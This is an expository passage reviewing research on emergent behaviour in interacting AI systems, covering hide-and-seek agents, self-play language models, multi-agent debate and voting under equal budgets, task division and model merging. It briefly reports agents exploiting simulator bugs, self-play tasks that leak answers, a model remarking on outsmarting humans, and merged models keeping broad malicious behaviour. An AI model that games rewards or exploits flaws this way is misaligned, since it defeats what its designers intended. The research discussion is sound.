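In chess, the designers know every legal move, even if they cannot tell which ones are good. At OpenAI, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in a less constrained world, with walls, movable boxes and ramps (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*). The hiders received +1 each moment they were all out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Neither team received a reward for touching a box or a ramp.

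Six phases of strategy followed, each a response to the one before. The seekers first learned to chase the hiders, who learned to run away. The hiders then built shelters out of boxes at the start of each game, while the seekers could not move. The seekers learned to push ramps against the shelters and climb in, so the hiders began to lock the ramps in place or bring them into the shelters beforehand.

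In the fifth phase, seekers exploited a flaw in the simulator that let an agent grab a box and move it while standing on top of it, which no real person could do. Seekers used a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then rode the box to the shelter and dropped in. The hiders responded by locking every box before the seekers could move. In other runs, hiders exploited the simulated physics to push ramps out of the playing area, and seekers ran a ramp into a wall at an angle that launched them into the air.

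Riding a box goes beyond the written specification at least as clearly as building a shelter does, because the designers had not even meant to allow it. Training reinforces whatever earns reward, whether that is a clever plan or the exploitation of a programming error, so surprising behavior alone is poor evidence of intelligence.

The designers also supplied more than a simple reward. They chose the physics, let agents move, grab and lock objects, and penalised those that strayed too far from the playing area. They also put ramps in a world where getting over a wall was useful, so the agents discovered a use for ramps rather than inventing them.

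Baker and colleagues compared competition with intrinsic motivation, a method that rewards an agent for things like reaching unfamiliar situations. Competition led to skills much closer to those people care about, such as building and navigation. The researchers also used tests of memory and manipulation to check whether hide-and-seek had taught the agents anything more general. Agents that had played it did modestly better on several of the tests. By Chollet's criterion, this improvement matters more than the shelters, because the criterion is how much experience of one task helps in learning another.

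### Signals that nobody defined

Networks can also develop a code for communicating with each other. In 2017 Angeliki Lazaridou, Alexander Peysakhovich and Marco Baroni trained a pair of networks on a guessing game. The sender got two pictures, along with which one was the target, and sent one symbol from a fixed list. The receiver got the same pictures and the symbol, and had to pick the target. Both earned a reward if the receiver picked correctly, and with training they succeeded almost every time.

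The designers fixed the game, the number of symbols and the shared reward, but not what any symbol meant. With two kinds of picture and two symbols, two codes work equally well, and which one a pair of networks adopts depends on chance. A symbol's meaning depends on both networks, because the symbol is useful only if the receiver responds to it in the way the sender was trained to rely on.

The codes were less like language than they first appeared. In 2018 Diane Bouchacourt and Baroni found that networks trained on real photographs could also play the game with pictures of random noise. The networks were rewarded for telling two pictures apart, and they had evidently learned only a shared, low-level way of doing so, which did not require words for dogs or chairs.

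### Removing the objective

Alastair Channon argued in the 1990s that it was a mistake to give networks any objective. Channon (1996), in *The Evolutionary Emergence route to Artificial Intelligence*, reasoned that nobody understands intelligence well enough to program it, so the alternative is to build something that "outperforms the specifications that we give it". A genetic algorithm evolves candidate solutions by copying, mixing and mutating them, normally using a formula called a fitness function to score them and determine which reproduce. A fitness function brings the problem back, because whoever writes it has to specify what counts as good. Natural evolution has no such formula. Organisms live, reproduce or die, and some behaviours fare better than others.

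One of his examples was a 1987 experiment by Sannier and Goodman, in which simple programs lived in a world with two patches of food that had opposite seasons. Some programs evolved into "farmers", which stayed on one patch, and others into "nomads", which travelled between the two to arrive at each in summer. When the researchers separated them, the farmers survived but the nomads did not, because patches became less productive when nothing ate from them. The nomads' way of life was in a strict sense a property of the group, since it depended on the farmers.

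Channon built a similar world for neural networks, usually a grid of 20 by 20 squares whose edges joined up. Each individual's genes determined the wiring of its network. Evolution changed the wiring, and individuals did not learn during their lifetimes, so no gradient descent was involved. Five outputs triggered actions he had programmed: reproducing with the individual in front, killing it, turning left, turning right and moving forward. Any other outputs did nothing directly, but an individual received them as inputs when it faced the one producing them.

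Individuals that spun around while reproducing or killing did well at first. Later ones moved forward and killed whatever was in their way. Once killing had emptied much of the grid, networks appeared with internal loops that kept them active when no others were near. Towards the end, some seemed to use the spare outputs to recognise each other, since they repeatedly bumped into similar individuals without killing them but attacked most others. Channon was not sure of this, because the networks had too many connections to follow. Runs usually ended when very effective killers wiped out most of the population and then died, leaving a few individuals that could not move.

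In *The Evolutionary Emergence of Socially Intelligent Agents*, Channon and Damper describe a later version that gave clearer results. In every run, the first species to dominate turned in tight circles while trying to fight and reproduce. Its members used their neighbours' outputs to stay active. A second species then evolved that turned to face the circlers and held its direction while trying to kill them and reproduce. The first species created conditions that favoured the second, much as in hide-and-seek.

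Channon and Damper argue that artificial selection can select only for what someone specifies, so anything else that emerges must come from natural selection. Hide-and-seek is a good counterexample because its designers rewarded only staying hidden or finding others, yet competition under that fixed reward produced much more elaborate behaviour than Channon's world did. A simple objective can leave the means of achieving it unspecified. Legg and Hutter later wrote down an objective for general intelligence, but no program can compute it, so Channon's doubt about specifying intelligence still has some force in practice.

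The designer still influences what evolves after the fitness function is removed. Channon chose the five actions and where newborn individuals would appear, and both choices determined which behaviours were advantageous. Removing the fitness function also took away a way to measure progress, so someone has to watch the world and decide whether its inhabitants are getting cleverer. Channon and Damper found their networks too hard to analyse beyond the first species or two.

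### The case that intelligence is social

Channon and Damper concluded that agents should evolve in a society of other agents. A more general version of this idea is that intelligence itself arises socially rather than belonging to a single mind. Animals that live in groups have to compete with rivals, anticipate deception and learn from neighbours, and human culture accumulates discoveries that no individual could make in a lifetime. AI systems have become very good at absorbing data, so they are increasingly limited by the supply of new data. Other learners can provide it, because each learner's new strategy presents the rest with a situation they have not met before.

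The argument about data is persuasive. AlphaZero could not have learned from existing games between players of its own strength, because no such players existed. Programs for the video game StarCraft II and the negotiation game Diplomacy also benefited from populations or models of other players. These results show that other learners are a good source of experience, but not that intelligence requires them. R1-Zero improved greatly at mathematics by working alone on fixed problems. Human culture also depends on people keeping and passing on what earlier generations found, whereas rock-paper-scissors learners that train only against the latest opponent lose what they learned against earlier ones.

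### Language models that set their own problems

A language model can do the equivalent of playing a copy of itself by setting itself problems. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained one model in two roles, a proposer that writes programming tasks and a solver that attempts them. The proposer writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. The solver must then recover the program, the input or the output, whichever the researchers hide.

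Suppose the program doubles every number in a list and adds up the results, so the input [1, 2] gives 6. In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input and must work out the output. In abduction, it sees the program and the output and must find any input that produces it, so [3] is also correct. In induction, it sees some inputs and outputs with a short description and must write a program that also handles examples it has not seen. Python checks every answer, so people don't have to grade them.

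The solver receives a reward of 1 for a right answer. The proposer receives nothing for a task that the solver always or never gets right, and otherwise receives 1 minus the solver's success rate. If the solver succeeds in four attempts out of eight, the proposer receives 0.5, and if it succeeds once, 0.875. The formula therefore gives the largest reward for tasks that the solver gets right only once, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as rewarding moderate difficulty.

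The researchers started from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a model already trained on a large amount of text and code. Self-play training raised its average score on a set of coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best earlier model of the same size, trained on about 57,000 problems selected by people, scored 1.8 points lower. The mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although every self-play task was about code. When the researchers began with human-written programming exercises instead of the model's own, coding scores rose faster at first but levelled off at about the same point, and mathematics scores ended up lower.

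"Zero data" describes only this last stage of training, because the base model had already been trained on an enormous amount of human text. The gains also depended on what the base model had learned from that text. Coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. A weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, gained only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from training on problems that people had selected. We would expect this if self-play mostly brings out abilities that earlier training has made possible.

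The researchers also tested how much the proposer's training contributed. With the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, full training raised the average from 39.8 to 46.8. When they rewarded only the solver, the average still reached 45.4, so 5.6 of the 7 points did not require rewarding good proposals. However, the test does not isolate the effect of interaction, because the two roles share weights, so training the solver also changes the proposer.

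Some behaviour in these experiments resembles the signals and exploits of earlier ones. Zhao and colleagues found that performance dropped significantly when they removed comments from the proposer's programs. They suggest that the comments gave the solver hints, making some otherwise impossible tasks solvable. Some programs also contained variables that gave away the answer, but the researchers left these in because removing them lowered performance too. The trained Llama model once wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". That is worrying, but a single remark from a model trained on human writing is weak evidence of what self-play teaches.

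The designers still specified the three kinds of task, the prompts, the rewards and the Python checker. They allowed only programs that give the same output every time, and banned some software packages. They also supplied one starting program, f(x) = x, which returns its input, though they say the model could have started without it.

### Why the improvement stops

R-Zero, another system from 2025, has no outside checker. One copy of a model invents problems, another answers each one several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base and measured a rise from 44.9 to 49.6 on tests with checkable answers. With a model twice the size, the score rose from 50.7 to 55.0. Performance peaked in the second round and then fell.

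Majority voting can fail on problems the model usually gets wrong. Suppose the model gives one of two answers to a problem and is right 60% of the time. A majority of five independent attempts is then right 68% of the time, so voting gives more accurate training answers than a single attempt. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right 32% of the time, and training on it reinforces the mistake. R-Zero tends to select problems at the limit of the solver's ability, where the vote becomes unreliable.

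A proposer can also follow its instructions and still produce tasks that teach nothing. Liu, Qi and colleagues, in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, cite Absolute Zero as a case in which the proposer drifted towards trivial problems like f(x) = x. In Zhao and colleagues' own account, however, the designers supplied f(x) = x, and the trivial tasks appeared only in a side experiment. They had asked the model to build new programs from earlier ones, hoping for harder tasks, but the new program often just returned the earlier one's result, so that f(g(x)) = g(x). It used the earlier program as instructed but was no harder, and they abandoned the idea.

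### Three conditions for continued improvement

Liu and colleagues divide self-improvement into three roles: a proposer that sets tasks, a solver that attempts them and a verifier that judges the attempts. They argue that such a system stalls when the data it adds contains nothing new that the solver can learn, and they give three conditions for avoiding this.

The first condition is that the proposer, solver and verifier improve together. Setting or checking a problem is often easier than solving it, so a weaker proposer and verifier can train a stronger solver. But as the solver improves, the proposer's problems become too easy and the verifier's judgements too crude, so the solver's progress has to be used to improve them too. The second condition is that capacity grows, through more parameters or longer reasoning, because a fixed model can learn only so much. The third is that the system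 looks for outside information based on what the solver currently gets wrong.

Their experiments support their account of the problem better than their proposed solution. In one, they estimated epiplexity to measure how much solvers of different sizes could learn from tasks written by three models. By this estimate, stronger models wrote tasks with more to learn. As the solver got larger, the amount it could learn rose and then fell, so a bigger model does not automatically get more out of the same tasks.

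In another experiment, they ran Absolute Zero's method on a 3-billion-parameter model for nine rounds. On abduction tasks, the solver's average reward rose from 0.147 to 0.941. A well-formatted wrong answer scores −0.5, so if every answer was well formatted, the solver's success rate rose from about 43% to 96%. The solver may have improved, or the tasks may have become easier, and we can't tell which from the reward alone. The proposer's reward fell from −0.15 to −0.46 over the same rounds, although Liu and colleagues write that rewards rose for all three kinds of task. The proposer's reward would fall if it were running out of good tasks.

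Liu and colleagues' estimates of learnable structure varied sharply between rounds. For induction, the estimates were close to 76,000 bits in five rounds and about 460,000 in the other four. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of unstable self-play, but it could also come from their method, which trains a model on each round's data several times and takes the estimate from the pass with the best overall score. A small difference in the data could change which pass is chosen, and so change the estimate by a large amount. Neither experiment tested whether a system that met the three conditions would keep improving.

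### A judge that keeps learning

Chu and colleagues came closer to such a test in August 2026 with J-Zero, in which a challenger writes tasks, a solver answers them, and a separate judge network scores the answers. The solver's reward rises with its score, while the challenger's falls. The judge also trains in every round, which makes J-Zero a test of the first condition.

Training the judge on its own scores would reinforce its errors, so the researchers looked for pairs of answers where one should be better because of how the networks produced it. In one kind of pair, the solver's answer counts as better than the challenger's because only the solver has trained to answer. In the other, an answer assembled from solutions to parts of a task counts as better than one the solver wrote in a single attempt.

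They checked these assumptions with an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the first kind of pair, it preferred the solver's answer 88% of the time at the start and about 66% later. In the second kind, it preferred the assembled answer 21% of the time in the first round and 70 to 80% towards the end. So at first the second rule mostly trained the judge to prefer the worse answer, but it became useful once the solver could handle the parts.

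J-Zero improved through all ten rounds. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the score on checkable tests rose from 44.9 to 54.4, and the score on open-ended tasks such as creative writing rose from 9.6 to 20.8. When the researchers froze the judge, scores followed the same course for about three rounds, then levelled off at 52.7 on the checkable tests and 16.4 on the open-ended tasks. Training the judge alongside the solver therefore seems to delay the plateau. However, the model still gained 7.8 points on checkable tests with a frozen judge, compared with 9.5 in the full run, so most of that improvement did not depend on the judge learning.

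J-Zero trained for ten rounds without meeting two of Liu and colleagues' three conditions, since its networks did not grow and it did not search for outside information. The run was fairly short, with only 15 training steps for the solver in each round. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, and larger ones might behave differently.

### How much outside information a group needs

J-Zero also had more help from people than its name suggests. Its judge started as a reward model that other researchers had trained on preferences people helped select. Chu and colleagues stopped training each system when its benchmark scores began to fall, and kept the version from just before. People wrote the benchmark tests, and a system without access to the scores would have no signal for when to stop.

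Interacting networks need outside information, and whether this defeats the claim that they can exceed what their designers specify depends on what the information is for. AlphaZero needed only the rules, because they settle who has won and imply everything about good play. Absolute Zero is similar for programming tasks, where Python computes a program's output more reliably than the solver can but supplies no facts about the world. In both cases, people supply a way to check results, and the networks can learn things that nobody worked out beforehand.

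A checker of this kind can't give the networks facts about the world, such as which poems people like, and the data processing inequality implies that they can't get those facts from each other if neither has them. A sealed group of networks therefore couldn't come to understand everything. This limits the claim that networks can gain abilities beyond their specification by learning from each other, but does not refute it, since people also depend on teaching and their surroundings.

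Designers can also give networks access to information without selecting it themselves. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), a proposer writes questions that require several searches to answer, and a solver learns to find the answers with a search engine. As the solver improves, the proposer gets less reward for simple questions, so it writes more complex ones. The designers chose the search engine and the rewards but wrote none of the questions. Even so, Liu and colleagues list Dr. Zero and R-Zero among the systems whose performance peaked early and then declined, so access to outside information is evidently not enough to keep a system improving.

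## Controlled comparisons: several models against one with the same resources

A group of trained models that exchange messages often does better than one of its members alone, but the group also uses more computation, and a single model usually improves with more computation too. An equal-budget comparison gives both the same amount, so any remaining difference is more likely to come from how the group works together.

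### Voting, debate and division

The simplest way to combine models is a majority vote. The voters can all be copies of one network, because a language model usually draws each word at random from its predicted probabilities and so may answer the same question differently each time. In a debate, the models answer separately, then read each other's answers and revise their own, often for several rounds, before a final vote. A group can also divide a task. A planner splits it into parts, other agents do the parts, and another agent assembles the results.

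Suppose five models each answer a question and then debate for two rounds, writing 15 answers in all. If the group does better than one model that answered once, the reason may be the debate or simply the larger number of answers. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* that most comparisons do not separate these explanations, since researchers have rarely controlled for the number of model calls, the total cost or the number of retries.

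### What debate adds to a vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared the votes of five copies of a model before and after debate on seven tests, ranging from arithmetic to medical questions. A single copy of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72%, a vote without debate 77%, and the best form of debate 74%. For Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 62%, 72% and 70%. The debates used more computation than the plain vote but did worse on average, and longer debates mostly did worse than shorter ones.

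Choi and colleagues also have a theorem that would explain this. In their model of debate, each debater assigns points to every possible answer and gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the points. After each round, each debater adds one point to an answer for every debater that gave it.

Five debaters might each start with three points for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. Each debater then adds a point to an answer for every debater who gives it. If four of the five answer correctly, everyone has seven points and three, and is now right 70% of the time. If only two answer correctly, everyone has five and five, or 50%. On average three are right, which gives six and four, or 60% again. A debate can therefore raise or lower belief in the right answer, but the expected belief stays the same, which makes the process a martingale.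 The theorem requires each debater's belief to equal the average belief of the debaters it listens to, as it does when identical debaters all hear each other.

Debate can make the final vote slightly less accurate. In the example, a vote before the debate is right 68.3% of the time, but a vote after one round is right only 66.7% of the time. After that round, all five debaters hold the same new belief, so bad luck in the first round misleads them together.

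These debaters only count answers, so a correct proof has no more influence on them than a bad guess. Choi and colleagues also tracked real models, which might recognise the better argument, and found that their average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round. There were exceptions in both directions. On arithmetic, Qwen copies that debated for three rounds scored 67%, while a single copy scored 81%, so debate apparently did harm there. On medical questions, copies told to act as a doctor, a psychologist and other specialists scored 84% after a debate and 82% with a plain vote.

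Debate helped much more when the researchers stopped any copy that had reached the right answer from changing it. After five rounds, Qwen's average was 83% instead of 71%. But this rule requires knowing the right answers, which the group does not. When the researchers used the majority's answer in place of the right one, the average was about 76%, roughly the same as a vote with no debate.

### The argument for a single reader

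Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a more general argument against teams. Let Y be the right answer to a question, C everything a single model has to read, and M the messages that the members of a team pass to each other. The members write M from C, so by the data processing inequality M cannot carry more information about Y than C does:

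I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Tran and Kiela add a second step because having more information does not by itself guarantee fewer mistakes. A single reader with C could write the same messages as the team and answer from them in the same way, so it would make mistakes exactly as often. The best possible use of C must be at least as good as this, so an ideal single reader cannot do worse than the team.

The proof is correct, but it assumes ideal readers with unlimited computation. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2025) partly fills this gap by proving that, for transformers, one agent can do whatever a team does with the same total amount of work, up to a constant factor. A team may still finish sooner, though only by communicating more, and it can take in more text than a single model. The ideal-reader proof also assumes that the team has no information of its own.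 If one member can search the web and the single reader can't, the messages may contain information that C lacks.

Real models also don't use everything they read. Tran and Kiela therefore predicted that a single model would usually outperform a team with the same budget, but that teams would catch up when the single model used its text poorly.

### Equal budgets in practice

To test this, Tran and Kiela used two sets of questions, FRAMES and MuSiQue, that require a model to link several facts, for example to work out where the spouse of a film's director was born. They used only the MuSiQue questions that need four such links. The models were Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. Tran and Kiela limited the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a single model or a team could use for reasoning, and the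 members of a team had to share its limit.

They tried five kinds of team. In the first, members worked through the steps of a question in order, and in the second they worked on separate parts in parallel. The third gave members roles such as solver, fact-finder and sceptic. In the fourth, members debated, and in the fifth they answered independently and a judge picked the best answer. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, over all the models and both sets of questions.

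| Limit on reasoning tokens | Single model | Steps in order | Parts in parallel | Roles | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 |

The team with a judge did worst at small budgets but reached 42.0% with 10,000 tokens. The single model had the highest average at budgets of 500 tokens and above, though at 10,000 it led three of the five teams by less than one point. Extra thinking therefore brought most teams closer to the single model without giving teams an overall advantage.

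At 100 tokens, four of the five teams did better than the single model. Tran and Kiela discount this result because neither side can do any useful reasoning in so few tokens. Part of the teams' lead may also come from extra computation, since a team calls the model several times and each call may produce some extra thinking. Debate's lead at this budget was about 14 points with the two Gemini models but only about 2 with the others, and Tran and Kiela could measure Gemini's thinking only approximately. With a limit of 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, a Gemini 2.5 Flash team working in order used about twice as many thinking tokens as the single model. The single model's lead at larger budgets is therefore more impressive than it looks, because it often used less computation than the teams.

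Teams did well in some cases that the averages don't show. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a limit of 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0% on MuSiQue and the single model 41.9%. When Tran and Kiela told the single model to look for ambiguities before answering, its score rose to 45.5%, removing most of the difference. Teams and single models also failed on different questions. In one comparison on MuSiQue with Gemini 2.5 Flash, there were 124 questions that only the single model got right and 72 that only the team did. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, which sometimes led it to an answer the single model had missed and sometimes away from the question.

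Tran and Kiela then damaged the text that Qwen3-30B had to use. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single model still beat a team whose members worked in sequence. When they replaced 70%, the team was clearly better. An ideal reader of the damaged text would still do at least as well as any team using the same text, so the team's lead reflects a weakness of the real model. The single model stayed ahead when Tran and Kiela added irrelevant sentences instead, and it had a small lead even when they deleted 70% of the tokens.

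### Tasks with many steps

The strongest claims for teams of models concern long tasks, which give a model many chances to fail. In 2025 Tang and colleagues proved that a team's relative advantage grows without limit as the number of steps increases. In the theorem's setup, as *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) describes it, several agents attempt each step independently, and whenever at least one is right, a selector picks a right answer with some fixed probability.

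For instance, if a model gets each step right 90% of the time, at least one of three independent attempts will be right 99.9% of the time. If a selector then picks a right answer 95% of the time when there is one, the team gets 94.9% of steps right. Over ten steps, the team finishes without a mistake 59% of the time and the single model 35%. Over 50 steps, the figures are 7.3% and 0.5%, so the team succeeds about 14 times as often.

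The budgets are unequal because the team makes three attempts at every step and the single model makes one. Anchan and Sen also point out that the models in this team don't divide up the work. The benefit comes from repeated attempts, which one model could make by itself.

The theorem also assumes that the attempts fail independently, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If most copies get the same 3% of questions wrong however often they try, adding voters cannot bring the error below 3%. Anchan and Sen conclude that a vote among many copies is better than one model that thinks for longer with the same total resources if the share of such questions is smaller than the single model's error rate once further thinking stops helping.

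Repeated attempts can still be very effective. Meyerson and colleagues, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), used them on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Even a model that averaged one mistake per million moves would have only a 35% chance of finishing without an error.

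The MAKER system gave each move to a fresh agent that saw only what it needed for that move. Other agents attempted the same move until one answer was three votes ahead. If each attempt is wrong once in a thousand times and the errors are independent, a wrong answer would get three votes ahead first about once in a billion moves. The whole run would then succeed about 99.9% of the time.

MAKER finished the puzzle without an error. A few moves needed noticeably more votes than the rest, so the agents probably sometimes made the same mistakes when voting. According to Anchan and Sen, no single agent comes close to an error-free run, but a short ordinary program can also solve the puzzle. The run is therefore evidence about reliability rather than about discovering how to solve a problem. The engineers had already divided the task into single moves and decided what each agent would see.

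### An expert's division of labour

A team that worked out its own division of labour would be better evidence that a group can go beyond what its designers specify. Jwalapuram and colleagues tested six frameworks that try to do this by choosing the agents, their roles and their working order, either for each question or by searching in advance for a design that does well on practice questions. Some of the researchers had helped build two of the frameworks, so they had no obvious reason to want those two to fail.

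One study compared each framework with a vote among five answers from the same model. The tests covered science, advanced mathematics, software repair and research in a large collection of documents. The vote usually did better, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The frameworks helped significantly only in mathematics, and only with the strong models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Many of the teams did little as teams. In one framework, the GPT-5 agents all agreed immediately in more than 90% of cases. Its accuracy was 53.4% when the agents had specialist roles and 54.4% when they were all plain assistants. Another framework searched for good designs and ended with 14, but half of these were ordinary voting schemes, which ran the same prompt three times and combined the answers.

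These tasks may have been unsuitable for teams, so the researchers built one that should suit them. Each problem contains 30 days of share prices for several companies and the trades of several investors. The system has to work out when each investor could have reached a certain profit or loss, and which of them could have done so first or last. Different agents can handle different investors, and each needs only a small part of the price tables.

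GPT-5 with voting solved 57.0% of these problems. The best automated framework scored 6 points higher at nearly twice the cost. A team that the researchers designed themselves solved 96.5%, for about 16% more than voting cost. One of its agents turned the question into a structured list of investors and conditions. For each investor, another agent found the relevant prices and a third did the calculations from that short extract. A Python program started the agents, passed the data between them and made the final comparison.

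Most of the new intelligence in this system came from the researchers. They had invented the problems, so they knew which steps led to an answer, and they wrote those steps into the agents' roles and the program. The agents only had to carry them out. Chollet would say that the developers had solved this kind of problem before the system saw its first example.

Even so, the plan was useful only with a capable model. The same design raised the open model GPT-OSS-120B from 26.1% to 36.1%, but GPT-4o only from 22.1% to 22.6%, because GPT-4o kept making mistakes in finding prices and calculating. GPT-5 had learned to do both well enough for the plan to work. The team therefore did much better than a single model's votes, but by following a plan that its designers had specified. Testing a single GPT-5 with the same plan and Python code would show how much of the 39.5-point gain required separate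 agents.

### When dividing a task pays

Tran and Kiela's results seem to contradict those of the expert team and MAKER. Anchan and Sen argue that the two sets of results mostly come from different conditions. A model's context is the text it takes into account when it writes, and many models make more mistakes as their context gets longer. Anchan and Sen call this the attention tax. Giving part of a task to a fresh agent avoids some of these mistakes, but the new agent has to rely on a summary of the earlier work. The problems this causes are the handoff tax.

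Anchan and Sen give the example of an agent that checks a ledger, one transaction per step. They define the loss on a step as minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the step succeeds. If steps fail independently, the losses add up, and a task with a total loss of G succeeds with probability e^(−G). The loss on each step is 0.002 plus 0.000005 for every token in the context. The task begins with 1,000 tokens of instructions, and each transaction adds 400. They chose these numbers as plausible illustrations.

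At step t, a single agent has 1,000 + 400t tokens in its context, so its loss on that step is 0.007 + 0.002t. Over L steps, the losses add up to

0.001L² + 0.008L

Now let a fresh agent handle each transaction. The first has 1,400 tokens in its context and a loss of 0.009. Every later agent also reads a 300-token summary, so it has 1,700 tokens and a loss of 0.0105, to which the handoff adds 0.02. The total is

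0.009 + 0.0305(L − 1) = 0.0305L − 0.0215

Subtracting this from the single agent's total leaves

0.001(L − 1)(L − 21.5)

For ledgers of more than one step, this is positive only when L is greater than 21.5. Division therefore first wins at 22 steps.

| Steps | Loss, single agent | Loss, one step per agent | Success, single agent | Success, one step per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.180 | 0.284 | 83.5% | 75.3% |
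| 21 | 0.609 | 0.619 | 54.4% | 53.8% |
| 22 | 0.660 | 0.650 | 51.7% | 52.2% |
| 50 | 2.900 | 1.504 | 5.5% | 22.2% |
| 100 | 10.800 | 3.029 | 0.002% | 4.8% |

Giving each agent only one transaction is not the best division, because every transaction then adds the loss from a handoff. With five transactions per agent, the total loss over ten transactions is 0.1575, already slightly below the single agent's 0.180. For long ledgers with these numbers, Anchan and Sen's formula gives an optimum of four or five transactions per agent.

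If the model read long contexts as reliably as short ones, the loss per token would be zero. Handoffs would then only add to the total loss, and a single agent would do best at every length, as Tran and Kiela conclude for an ideal reader. MAKER is near the other extreme, because its task was far too long for one agent and its handoffs lost almost nothing, since it could pass on the exact position of every disk. The share-price problems also have long contexts and parts that are easy to separate.

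Under the model, the number of agents probably does not matter much in itself. A single agent that wrote itself a summary, cleared its context and carried on would avoid the same attention tax and incur the same handoff tax. When every agent is a copy of one network, dividing a task among them is a way to manage memory and need not involve any exchange between different minds.

### Testing the prediction

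Anchan and Sen tested their model on generated ledgers, using gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open language model. Some transactions reversed or released earlier amounts and identified them only by number, so an agent needed either the earlier entries or a good note about them. As a single agent's context grew from under 2,000 tokens to over 36,000, the share of steps it got wrong rose from 2.7% to 71%. To measure the handoff tax, they had gpt-oss-20b process the same five transactions twice, once by continuing the conversation and once by starting again from a note.

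They calculated from these measurements that dividing ledgers into groups of five transactions should start to outperform a single agent at a depth of about 10. They then compared the two systems on 100 ledgers at each of three lengths. The single agent got the final balance right on 49% of ledgers with 20 transactions, 4% with 50 and none with 100. The divided system got 64%, 18% and 10% right. Their prediction used a slightly different measure, which ignored percentage fees because an earlier mistake makes every later fee wrong too. On that measure, the divided system came within 9 percentage points of the prediction at every length.

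It is a good test in one respect, because the prediction used no results from complete runs of the divided system. But all three lengths were beyond the predicted crossover, so the experiment did not show a single agent doing better on shorter ledgers. The plausible range for the crossover was 6 to 27 transactions, and the data were also compatible with no handoff tax. The researchers chose how to analyse the results only after all the runs were complete, and they tested just one model on one kind of ledger.

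The budgets were equal for each step but not in total. On ledgers with 20 transactions, the divided system wrote about twice as many tokens as the single agent, mostly because of the notes. With 100 transactions, the two wrote about the same number, but the single agent processed ten times as much input because it reread its growing context at every step. The comparison therefore favoured division on short ledgers, but the extra tokens cannot explain the result on the longest ones.

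An earlier pilot with the same model suggests that the attention tax depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Anchan and Sen put irrelevant text in front of arithmetic problems. With 63,000 tokens of it, the model got the sum wrong 6.0% of the time, hardly more than the 5.5% with almost none. But it left out the line meant to state its answer 25.5% of the time, compared with never when there was no extra text. Dividing the work could therefore help someone whose software needed that line, but would do little for someone who only wanted the right number.

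### Merging two networks' weights

Engineers can also combine trained networks by averaging their weights, without the networks exchanging any messages. This takes little compute, and people often use it to put the skills of several models into one. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) asked what merging does to abilities that models developed without being explicitly trained for them.

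In their main example, networks learned to read the internal activity of another model and answer questions about it. One network learned to classify what the activity represented, a second learned to answer questions about the model's hidden instructions, and a third trained on both tasks. The researchers tested whether each could discover a secret word that the other model had learned to conceal, a task none of the three had trained on. Neither of the first two got more than 9.5% of cases right, but the jointly trained network got 23.7%. The researchers also tried many ways of merging the first two, and the merged networks got between 6.2% and 12.6% right.

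Geometry explains much of this failure. The change that training makes to a network's weights can be represented as an arrow in a space with one dimension per weight. The arrows of the two separately trained networks define a plane, and every weighted average of them lies in that plane. The joint network's arrow lies mostly outside it. For the model used in the secret-word test, the best combination of the two separate arrows accounted for only 37% of the joint arrow's squared length.

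Zhou and Rodolà checked that the missing part mattered. With only that part added, the original model scored 0% on the secret words. When they gradually added it to the best combination of the two separate arrows, accuracy rose steadily from 9.7% to the full 23.7%. The ability therefore depended on the missing part and the rest working together.

Merging sometimes preserves behaviour that nobody trained for. The researchers also merged models that had become broadly malicious after training on narrow bad advice, like those that Betley and colleagues studied. When one model had learned from bad medical advice and the other from risky financial advice, the merged model kept 83–96% of the broad misbehaviour. Both parent models already had that behaviour, whereas neither parent in the secret-word test had much of the ability that joint training produced.

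The joint network's success shows that learning two tasks together can produce an ability that averaging two finished networks cannot recover. Because it was one network trained on both tasks, it does not show that separate networks gain anything by interacting. Zhou and Rodolà merged only adapters, small sets of changes added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. They did not test whether merging complete models would work better.

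## Population experiments: what groups of models do that their members do not

Teams that answer questions or check ledgers have a right answer to find. Researchers have also given groups of language models a choice between equally good options, to see what the groups settle on. Nobody specifies the outcome, so any pattern must come from the models, the rules of the experiment or how the members affect each other.

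### The naming game

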